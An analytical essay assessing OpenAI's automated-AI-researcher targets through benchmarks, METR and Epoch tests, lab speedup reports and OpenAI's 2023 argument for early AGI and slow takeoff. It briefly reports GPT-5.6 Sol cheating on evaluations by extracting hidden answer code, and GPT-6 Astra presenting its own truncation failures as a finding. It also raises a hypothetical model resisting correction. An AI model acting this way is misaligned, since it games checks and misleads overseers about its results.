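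OpenAI's best defence is that it didn't have to publish any of this. Kahn called the post "unusually granular", and much of the case against the intern claim comes from limitations that OpenAI disclosed. The company said it wanted to encourage other laboratories to publish similar data and help the field agree on measurement standards. It has also proposed that governments require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

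Outsiders have already drawn unflattering conclusions about the industry from the data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. He calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI's data implied for real work inside the company. The horizon in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, was 111 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark extrapolation or AI 2027 predicted.

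Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or depend on things the agent doesn't know. Part of Naam's gap therefore comes from how people specify tasks, and OpenAI's definition of an intern covers only well-defined tasks. Still, his result is a good reason not to infer from benchmarks that agents can reliably do several days of research.

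Publishing methods lets people like Naam check what follows from OpenAI's numbers, but not whether the numbers are right. OpenAI would have to let someone else grade the sessions to check that. It could give 200 randomly chosen tasks, each of which would take a person two to four days, to the outside assessors it announced in November, along with the full record of what the agents and researchers did. The assessors could then report how many tasks the agents finished and how much help they needed.

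### Did OpenAI meet the intern target?

OpenAI probably met the target as worded in September 2026. The definition allows human direction and sets no success rate, and agents that finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help can almost certainly complete some longer ones when a researcher steps in. The agents also likely "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's research, as Pachocki had promised, given how far requests for technical help have fallen and how much researchers say they would give up to keep their agents. But nobody has measured the size of that effect well, and the data are compatible with anything from a modest gain to research going nearly twice as fast.

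The data don't establish that agents can usually finish a three-day task that a researcher hands them. If the 20% extrapolation is roughly right, agents working alone fail at about four in five tasks of two to four working days. If an intern is expected to need occasional advice but otherwise be reliable, the target is unproven and probably missed.

This affects the March 2028 target too. Month-long projects require sevenfold growth in task length only if agents can already do three-day tasks dependably. In October 2026, they finished 35% of six-hour tasks. From that starting point, task length must grow about 27-fold in 17 months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. By the same extrapolation as before, agents in March 2026 finished 35% of tasks lasting about two hours, so task length at that success rate had been doubling about every four months. If that improvement was real,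 and didn't come from researchers choosing easier tasks, OpenAI is only slightly behind the necessary pace. But agents that failed at two projects out of three would make poor researchers, so the company also has to make them much more reliable.

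## Independent tests and scientific results bearing on the March 2028 target

On 6 November 2025, nine days after announcing its research targets, OpenAI forecast that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was pretty confident of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". OpenAI said its research progress appeared to point that way, but that it could be wrong. With 2026 nearly over, these forecasts are one way to check how well the company predicts its own progress.

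### The discoveries of 2026

In January the forecast looked about right. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, then thought AI worked at roughly the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Mathematicians had failed to settle it for 80 years, so the result was already more than a very small discovery.

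In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about ten long-standing problems that an internal version of Astra had solved or made substantial progress on. The computation would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices OpenAI charged for its existing model, Sol.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42% in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

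One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from those in which hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody has found a fast method and most experts think none exists.

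Suppose an engineer wants to split a network of computers into two groups so that as many cables as possible run between them. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but a standard method always gets at least 87.8% as many cables as the best split would. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard, so nobody should expect to improve on the standard method. Aaronson (2026) explained in *The Mathocalypse* that the same holds for a range of other optimisation problems.

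OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, a statement about programs with very little memory, perhaps a few hundred bits for an input of a million bits. It means that any yes-or-no problem such a program can solve by flipping coins can also be solved without coins, using memory of the same order. Few experts doubted this, but as Aaronson noted, a group of researchers had worked on proving it.

The Unique Games Conjecture was one of the main open questions in its field, so proving it would be more than a very small discovery, which might be a slightly better bound on some quantity that a dozen specialists care about. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones experts had been using. She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Human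 researchers had been making progress too, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) described three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result because of rumours about the AI proof.

OpenAI's first forecast was literally true, since a system that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture can also make very small discoveries. But anyone who relied on it to plan for 2026 would have been badly surprised. The more significant discoveries arrived about 15 months before 2028 began. This counts against the criticism that OpenAI exaggerates to attract investors, because here the company predicted far less than it achieved. But OpenAI also could not predict progress a year ahead in its own strongest subject, so its date for an automated AI researcher could easily be wrong by a year or more in either direction.

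### How far the mathematics carries over to AI research

OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9%, or 6% for full solutions. That is an extraordinary rate in mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computation. Even if every failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI would have paid at most about $11,000 per result. If a proof is written in Lean, a computer can reject it for almost no money if it is wrong.

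A 9% success rate would be much less useful in AI research. Suppose a system proposed 100 changes to the way OpenAI trains its models, and nine of them would help. If testing each change required thousands of chips for a week, OpenAI would spend 91 weeks on changes that didn't work. It would need a system that could predict which few were worth testing.

The 4,000 problems were also ready-made. Mathematicians had spent decades deciding which questions mattered and stating them precisely. An automated AI researcher would have to find most of its smaller questions itself, including ones nobody has thought to ask.

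Mathematics is also the subject in which OpenAI's models are strongest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Most AI research consists of writing software and running experiments, so the October results probably make OpenAI look closer to building an automated AI researcher than it is.

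The October papers are still good evidence that OpenAI's models can work coherently for long periods, which used to be in doubt. One of the papers, on the Riemann zeta function, contains a 199-page proof that a single bad step could have ruined. Pachocki said in March that OpenAI wanted models that could work coherently for as long as people do, and it seems to have them, at least in mathematics.

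### Tests of research judgement

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch AI's employees. The tasks, in five categories, are ones that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model must gather the background and use the tools that a member of staff would. The researchers grade its work against the standards they expect of an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

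*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met this standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model improved by 17 points and OpenAI's did not improve.

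Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions if a person had handed it in, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the model saves 65% of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who made that mistake without noticing might spend the next month studying an effect that didn't exist.

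Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness could be the hardest to work around, because a system that can't recognise better work won't improve much by reviewing its own.

The study covers only one small organisation, Epoch, and some failures, such as drawing a cluttered chart, reflect a mismatch with Epoch's house style that has little to do with AI research. Models can already do some of the work. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, and Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Another 17-point gain would bring Anthropic's best model almost to 100%. But the models may have gained their points on the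 easier items, as Hong and colleagues warned, in which case the last 18 points will take longer than the previous 17.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

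The evaluation task is more relevant to OpenAI's plans because designing evaluations is a large part of alignment research. Chen and colleagues' agents relied on tests that people had built, and agents that can't design their own tests will have to wait for people to design them.

AI helps a great deal when a computer can measure success. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than OpenAI's usage figures. But the experiment doesn't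 show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and running time is one of the easiest research outcomes to measure.

### Why checkable problems may advance faster

Developers train models on mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning, in which a program marks the answers instead of a person. A model could attempt programming problems a million times in a day and get a reliable mark each time. It may take three months to find out whether a research direction works, so a laboratory that pursued 100 directions at once would get only 400 marks a year. Many of those would be wrong, because a good idea can fail through bad luck or a bug.

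The same difference matters after training. If one in ten of a model's proofs is correct and a computer can check them, a laboratory can run the model repeatedly and keep a correct proof. Repeated runs don't help in this way with research plans if nobody can tell which plans are good.

Developers may find ways around this. Pachocki said in March 2026 that OpenAI was extending reinforcement learning to longer tasks and to subjects where answers are harder to check, according to the profile published with OpenAI's livestream transcript. AI graders could mark work that programs can't, although a model trained that way may learn mistakes its graders miss. A laboratory with enough computing power could also test many mediocre ideas and keep the ones that work. This would work much better for research on small models, where an experiment takes an hour, than for decisions about a training run that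 occupies a data centre for months.

### What time horizons measure

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. The researchers estimate how long an expert would need for each task, have an AI agent attempt them all, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

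chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person would need for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a *b* of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would have had roughly a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

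| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late summer 2026 | About one working week | Faisal, citing The Information |

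The last figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which also gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had expected slower growth. She predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about half the horizon she predicted, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra reached the 40-hour mark months before the end of 2026.

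The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that an error as large as the normal difference between people could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

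*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. For longer tasks the relationship was close to regular, which is reassuring for extrapolating from five hours, but nobody knows whether it continues to tasks of several months.

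A model can also appear to complete long tasks quickly by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the researchers treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. They detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model they had evaluated in the same setup.

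### Extrapolating to March 2028

Pachocki said in October 2025 that models could do tasks of about five hours. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed an intern that could do tasks of a few days, or perhaps 24 working hours. The number of doublings between the two is:

log₂(24 ÷ 5) ≈ 2.3

That is 2.3 doublings in a little over ten months, or one about every four and a half months. At the same pace, 24 hours would double almost four more times in another 18 months, to about 370 hours, or roughly nine working weeks. By that measure, OpenAI would comfortably reach month-long projects by March 2028, but not six-month projects.

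The result depends heavily on what "a few days" means, because a different reading changes both the starting point and the rate of growth.

| Meaning of "a few days" | Doublings since October 2025 | Task length 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Two days (16 hours) | 1.7 | About three working weeks |
| Three days (24 hours) | 2.3 | About nine working weeks |
| Five days (40 hours) | 3.0 | About 38 working weeks |

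The calculation also assumes that progress continues at a constant exponential rate, which a shortage of chips could prevent. It further assumes that a long project is hard mainly because it is long. That is wrong if a two-month project requires choices that never arise in a three-day task, such as whether to abandon the original idea.

More fundamentally, the two figures measure different things. Pachocki based his five-hour figure on contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, where OpenAI's models matched the best human competitors on short, self-contained problems with automatic marking. The "few days" in OpenAI's September post refers to research tasks that its intern can do under human direction, and the post gives no success rate. OpenAI's figures for late 2025 also differed. Nine days after Pachocki said five hours, the company wrote that AI could do software tasks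 that take a person "more than an hour".

METR's figures are a better basis because METR defines the success rate and uses similar methods throughout. If the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 870 hours, or five months of work, by March 2028. An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put the horizon anywhere from about nine weeks to a year of work. If the success curve kept the shape it had for GPT-5, the system would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 160 hours, or one month of work.

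On well-specified tasks with measurable results, the trend puts OpenAI on course for its target. The October data on requests from OpenAI's own researchers are far less encouraging, since agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both sets of figures can be right if much of the difference comes from how clearly people specify the tasks, as with the gap Naam found.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic found

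Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its progress. A speedup would be expected if AI were already close to automating AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

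A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer work, or using the term loosely for any help AI gives in building its successors. The two statements are also compatible if research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, because AI could then be a major reason progress stayed steady instead of slowing.

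METR reached a different conclusion after Anthropic gave its researchers unusually deep access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

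Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. She had not seen the unredacted report. Models improve both because developers find better methods and because they use more computing power, so if only the methods speed up, they must speed up by more than a factor of two. If methods had accounted for half of earlier progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that their labour and this computing power matter equally:

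rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to about ten times to account for new ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated the gain from their internal models at about twelve times.

The same formula helps explain why other laboratories have noticed so little speedup. OpenAI's November survey implied that agents made its researchers at most about 1.7 times as productive. That would speed up the search for better methods by a factor of 1.3 and overall progress by only about 15%, which could easily be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between successive models. DeepMind could have had a similar gain and still honestly reported no significant speedup. Anthropic may be far ahead of both, or its staff may be overestimating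 how much AI helps them.

### Outside forecasts of automated AI research

Some outsiders now expect automated AI research sooner than OpenAI does. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement. He pointed out that METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic's speedup had come several months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. He also listed reasons his conclusion could be wrong, including mistaken estimates, unforeseen bottlenecks and a decision by the laboratories to stop.

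Others expect it to take longer. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job in an earlier version of the test, and the AI failed every task. According to Hong and colleagues, he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. His forecast allows almost two years more than OpenAI's target, but his job isn't the same as building AI models, and he made the forecast before the models of late 2026 existed.

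Naam gives the strongest case against the early dates. An extrapolation from benchmarks put the best 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one implied by Google's, or about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. If OpenAI's agents are reliable only on 12-minute tasks, the company seems a long way from having agents that run month-long projects.

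Critics replied that some real tasks are impossible, and this is a serious problem for Naam's comparison. If one request in five is impossible or too vague to carry out, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. An agent slightly worse than perfect would then have an 80% horizon close to zero. The 12-minute figure may therefore reflect problems with the requests as much as the agents' ability.

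OpenAI could test this by asking some of its best researchers to attempt a random sample of the same requests. If the researchers also failed at one in five, Naam's gap would be far smaller. If they succeeded at nearly all, the agents would be much further from replacing a researcher than their benchmark scores suggest, and forecasts of full automation in 2027 would look far too early.

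## The argument that fast progress and gradual change go together

In February 2023 OpenAI argued that reaching AGI early could make the change that follows more gradual, even though people usually have more time to adapt to something that comes later. The argument matters more now that OpenAI has given a date for an automated AI researcher and some outsiders expect one sooner.

### The argument of February 2023

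Altman set out the argument in OpenAI's post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff after that could be slow or fast. That gives four combinations, shown here with invented years.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2036 | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2029 |
| Long timeline | AGI in 2045, superintelligence in 2053 | AGI in 2045, superintelligence in 2046 |

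"Many of us", Altman wrote, thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four. He gave the same grid in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as a critical review, *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?*, recounts. His case has three steps:

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because researchers have time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and everyone else has time to adapt.
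2. A short timeline makes a slow takeoff more likely. If AGI comes early, less unused computing power will have piled up (a *compute overhang*), and AI developers will find it easier to coordinate.
3. Developers can use the time well by releasing each system before the next one, so that they and the public learn from it while mistakes are still cheap.

The argument also assumes, though Altman didn't say so, that a slower takeoff makes up for the years of preparation lost by starting early. A long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better still, since people would have just as much time during the takeoff and more before it. Hurrying only makes sense if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely.

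In an invented example, AI turns out well 90% of the time after a slow takeoff and 50% of the time after a fast one. Takeoff has a 70% chance of being slow if AGI comes early, but only 40% if it comes late. Early AGI then turns out well 78% of the time, and late AGI 66%. But if the extra years of preparation before late AGI raised the odds of a good outcome after a fast takeoff from 50% to 70%, early and late AGI would be equally likely to turn out well.

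In his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander explained why many critics think the early start does more harm than good. Chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they bring dangerous AI closer even if they are harmless themselves. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted, and OpenAI was only one of the companies responsible.

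Alexander also gave OpenAI's side a better argument than OpenAI had published. He argued that research time shortly before dangerous systems arrive is worth more than research time long before, because researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Someone who worked on industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about controlling AGI. But alignment researchers told him that the models of 2023 already gave them as much work as they could handle. I find it hard to say who was right at the time, but later developments have supported OpenAI on this point. For example, researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once reasoning models existed.

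OpenAI can bring AGI forward by working faster, but it has much less control over the speed of takeoff, which depends mostly on the technology. If takeoff would be equally fast whenever it began, hurrying loses years that could be spent preparing. OpenAI's case therefore depends on whether starting earlier makes takeoff slower.

### Does an early start still prevent a compute overhang?

In an extreme case of an overhang, every laboratory would have stopped AI research in 2023 while factories went on making chips for other purposes. Whoever then discovered how to build AGI in 2040 could have run millions of copies almost at once. If laboratories use nearly every chip as it leaves the factory, a new method can't multiply the amount of AI so suddenly.

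Alexander added that early research uses up the easy efficiency improvements, so a very capable AI would have fewer left to make all at once. After that, progress would depend on computing power, which he expected to grow slowly and visibly. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to find $1 billion for the next set.

By October 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres and chips, so the growth in computing power is still easy to see but no longer slow. Building quickly doesn't create an overhang if there is enough demand to keep the chips in use, and OpenAI seems to have plenty. In September 2025, according to Fortune, Altman said that everything the company was building wouldn't be enough to serve "even the demand of ChatGPT".

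This is a good answer to the worry about idle chips, but OpenAI could quickly switch chips from serving ChatGPT users to running an automated AI researcher. If it had five million suitable chips in March 2028 and moved a fifth of them, the new system would have a million chips within days. The lost revenue and annoyed customers would ordinarily deter OpenAI, but they might not deter it much if it thought a rival was about to do the same.

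Better methods can have the same effect without new chips. In November 2025 OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about 40-fold a year. If that continued, an automated researcher that needed 200,000 chips in March 2028 would need 5,000 a year later, and the original 200,000 could run 40 of them. The fall may be much slower for the newest abilities, and some of it comes from cheaper chips rather than better methods. Even a fivefold fall in the chips needed would let the original 200,000 run five automated researchers instead of one.

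Starting early has prevented the kind of overhang Altman described in 2023, but OpenAI's building programme has given it a large stock of computing power that it could redirect, which weakens the argument considerably.

The overhang also makes it harder to slow progress later. If developers stopped training larger models for two years while their computing power doubled every year, they could resume with four times as much and make up much of the lost progress at once. To avoid this, they would have to limit how fast training runs grew after the pause or how many chips they bought during it. In his 2023 post, Altman suggested a version of the first option, in which the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models.

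### Do releases slow the race or speed it up?

Altman's other reason for hurrying was that companies could coordinate more easily early on. In early 2023 only a handful of companies, nearly all of them Western, could build the most advanced models, and most of their leaders took the risks seriously, at least in public. Five such companies can agree on a slowdown more easily than thirty, particularly if some of the thirty are in rival countries. Altman also thought it fortunate that AGI seemed to need huge amounts of computing power, because people would know who was working on it.

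Defenders of this argument sometimes say that a careful company with a two-year technical lead can spend those two years on safety whenever it likes. In their view, it should go at full speed to keep its lead until the systems are dangerous enough to be worth studying.

No AI company has kept a lead over its rivals. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and that small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. OpenAI had itself caught up with DeepMind, which had once expected to stay ahead. Alexander concluded that this research had moved everyone forward together and "burned timelines for no reason".

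Events since then mostly support him. By 2026 Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, and Pachocki was citing the need to stay at the frontier as a reason to automate research. A company that has to hurry to keep up has nothing to spare for safety.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that another company would have released a chatbot anyway, perhaps with less care. They can also argue that early warnings are valuable, because governments have time to respond if an AI does something alarming five years before the really dangerous systems arrive, whereas five months might not be enough. The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 was about as good a warning as one could hope for, because it was public and serious but OpenAI could still shut the models down. If OpenAI had kept its work secret until 2028, the first such incident might have involved a much more capable system.

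I think releases sped up the race, though we can't know what would have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT. Coordination is still possible because few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. But a short timeline gives them less time to reach an agreement, so it helps only if they start early.

### What people learn from iterative deployment

*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, contains the fullest defence of releasing AI in steps. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers could only prepare by practising on weak systems, treating them with great caution. The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current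 one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The argument has considerable merit. Millions of users will find faults that a few hundred testers never imagined, and a fault in a weak model does less harm than the same fault in a strong one. McKay reports in *OpenAI's Altman* that in December 2024 Altman spoke of the need to start "while the stakes are lower". A year later he called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard.

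Gradual releases only help people adapt if there is enough time between them. Alexander pointed out that someone who really wanted gradual change would release one AI, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February and was planning to announce GPT-4 soon afterwards. In 2026 it went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. If a parliament needs two years to pass a law and a better model appears every four months, six better models will have appeared by the time the law passes.

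Slower releases also carry a risk, since holding back a model may make the eventual jump in capability larger. But that is a reason to slow research as well as releases, rather than to keep both fast.

A deeper objection is that some mistakes allow no second attempt. Altman told Fridman that the only way he knew to solve a problem like alignment was "iterating our way through it" and limiting the number of situations in which developers have one chance to get it right. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?* answered that this isn't good enough unless the number falls to zero. For example, a hundred releases might teach OpenAI how to correct models that accept correction, and the next model might be the first that could successfully resist it. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in 2025 that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

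Still, probably no method could meet the critic's standard. A theory of alignment could also be wrong, and someone would eventually have to trust it with a real system. Iteration reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and it helps less when consecutive systems are less alike, as they would be in a fast takeoff.

OpenAI's account of its own history oversimplifies this trade-off. It cited its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quoted a version with the harsher word "disproportionate" in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting "the history of GPT-2 in a concerning way", in the words of Fortune (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in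 stages, which was already iterative deployment. He seems to be right, since OpenAI published a smaller version first and larger ones later. A developer can therefore be cautious and release in steps at the same time.

### A research system that the public never uses

An automated AI researcher fits this strategy badly, because OpenAI can get most of the benefit without releasing it. In 2025 the company had already said that if a model was too risky for general use, it might limit access to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

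OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) goes further and treats limited use inside the company as a form of iterative deployment. This use revealed faults that earlier tests had missed, which is a good reason to start with a small number of users. But only the developers learn this way. In 2023 Altman had also wanted the public to "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI, and governments to have time to put regulation in place.

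Outsiders must rely mostly on OpenAI's statements about future models. In September Altman told Axios (2026) to "take our word for it" that far more capable models were on their way. He may well have been right, but ministers can't design policy around a model they have never seen, and teachers can't find out which homework it makes pointless.

The gap could also widen without any increase in secrecy. Suppose OpenAI always uses a model internally for six months before releasing it. The length of tasks that AI can do has recently doubled every 3.6 months, and at that pace the internal model would handle tasks about three times as long as the public one could. If automated research doubled the pace, the internal model would handle tasks about ten times as long. OpenAI would have to shorten the delay to three months to keep the gap where it was, which would leave less time for safety tests.

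Society can handle a system well without everyone using it. Few people have operated a nuclear reactor, and countries regulate reactors by sending in inspectors. The outside organisations that OpenAI invited in November 2026 could do something similar for an automated researcher, provided they can publish what matters. This would work reasonably well for safety but do less for jobs and schools, where people learn by trying things. However, workers and schools mainly need to adapt to the public models that the researcher helps to build. Secrecy would deprive them of warning, perhaps a year of it if the research goes fast.

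### Could automated research turn a slow takeoff into a fast one?

Altman acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, when he called AI that can accelerate science "a special case" and wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, OpenAI expected it "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". OpenAI's March 2028 target is to build the kind of system that Altman treated as a special case.

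Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* that developers might soon build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor. He thought this would start a process that would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki predicted that within a few years AI doing AI research would become "the determining factor" in the pace of progress.

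Automated research doesn't have to produce a fast takeoff. Whether it does depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The table shows a hypothetical laboratory whose AI can do all of its research. The AI's ability, by some reasonable measure, first doubles in one year, and each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
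|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 6 years 1 month | 9 years 10 months |
| Equally long | 5 years | 5 years |
| 20% shorter | 3 years 4 months | 1 year 1 month |
| Half as long | 1 year 11 months | About 3 weeks |

If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the transition starts slowly and ends quickly, much as Altman described. If each takes 50% less time, people would have nearly two years of rapid but bearable change, followed by three weeks of change too fast for anyone to respond to. The first year looks the same in all four cases, so a calm first year would be poor evidence that the rest of the transition will be calm.

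More capable AI supplies more research labour, which shortens the time AI ability takes to double, but new ideas also get harder to find, which lengthens it. Cotra's formula, in which research speeds up with the square root of labour, gives a rough threshold for which effect is larger. If each doubling of ability doubles the labour and the number of chips stays the same, research becomes about 1.41 (√2) times as fast. Each doubling then takes less time than the last unless it needs at least 1.41 times as much research.

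Nobody knows that ratio for research that AI does alone. OpenAI will also add chips, which makes shorter doublings more likely. The evidence from other laboratories (a doubled pace at Anthropic but no significant speedup at Google DeepMind) fits several rows of the table.

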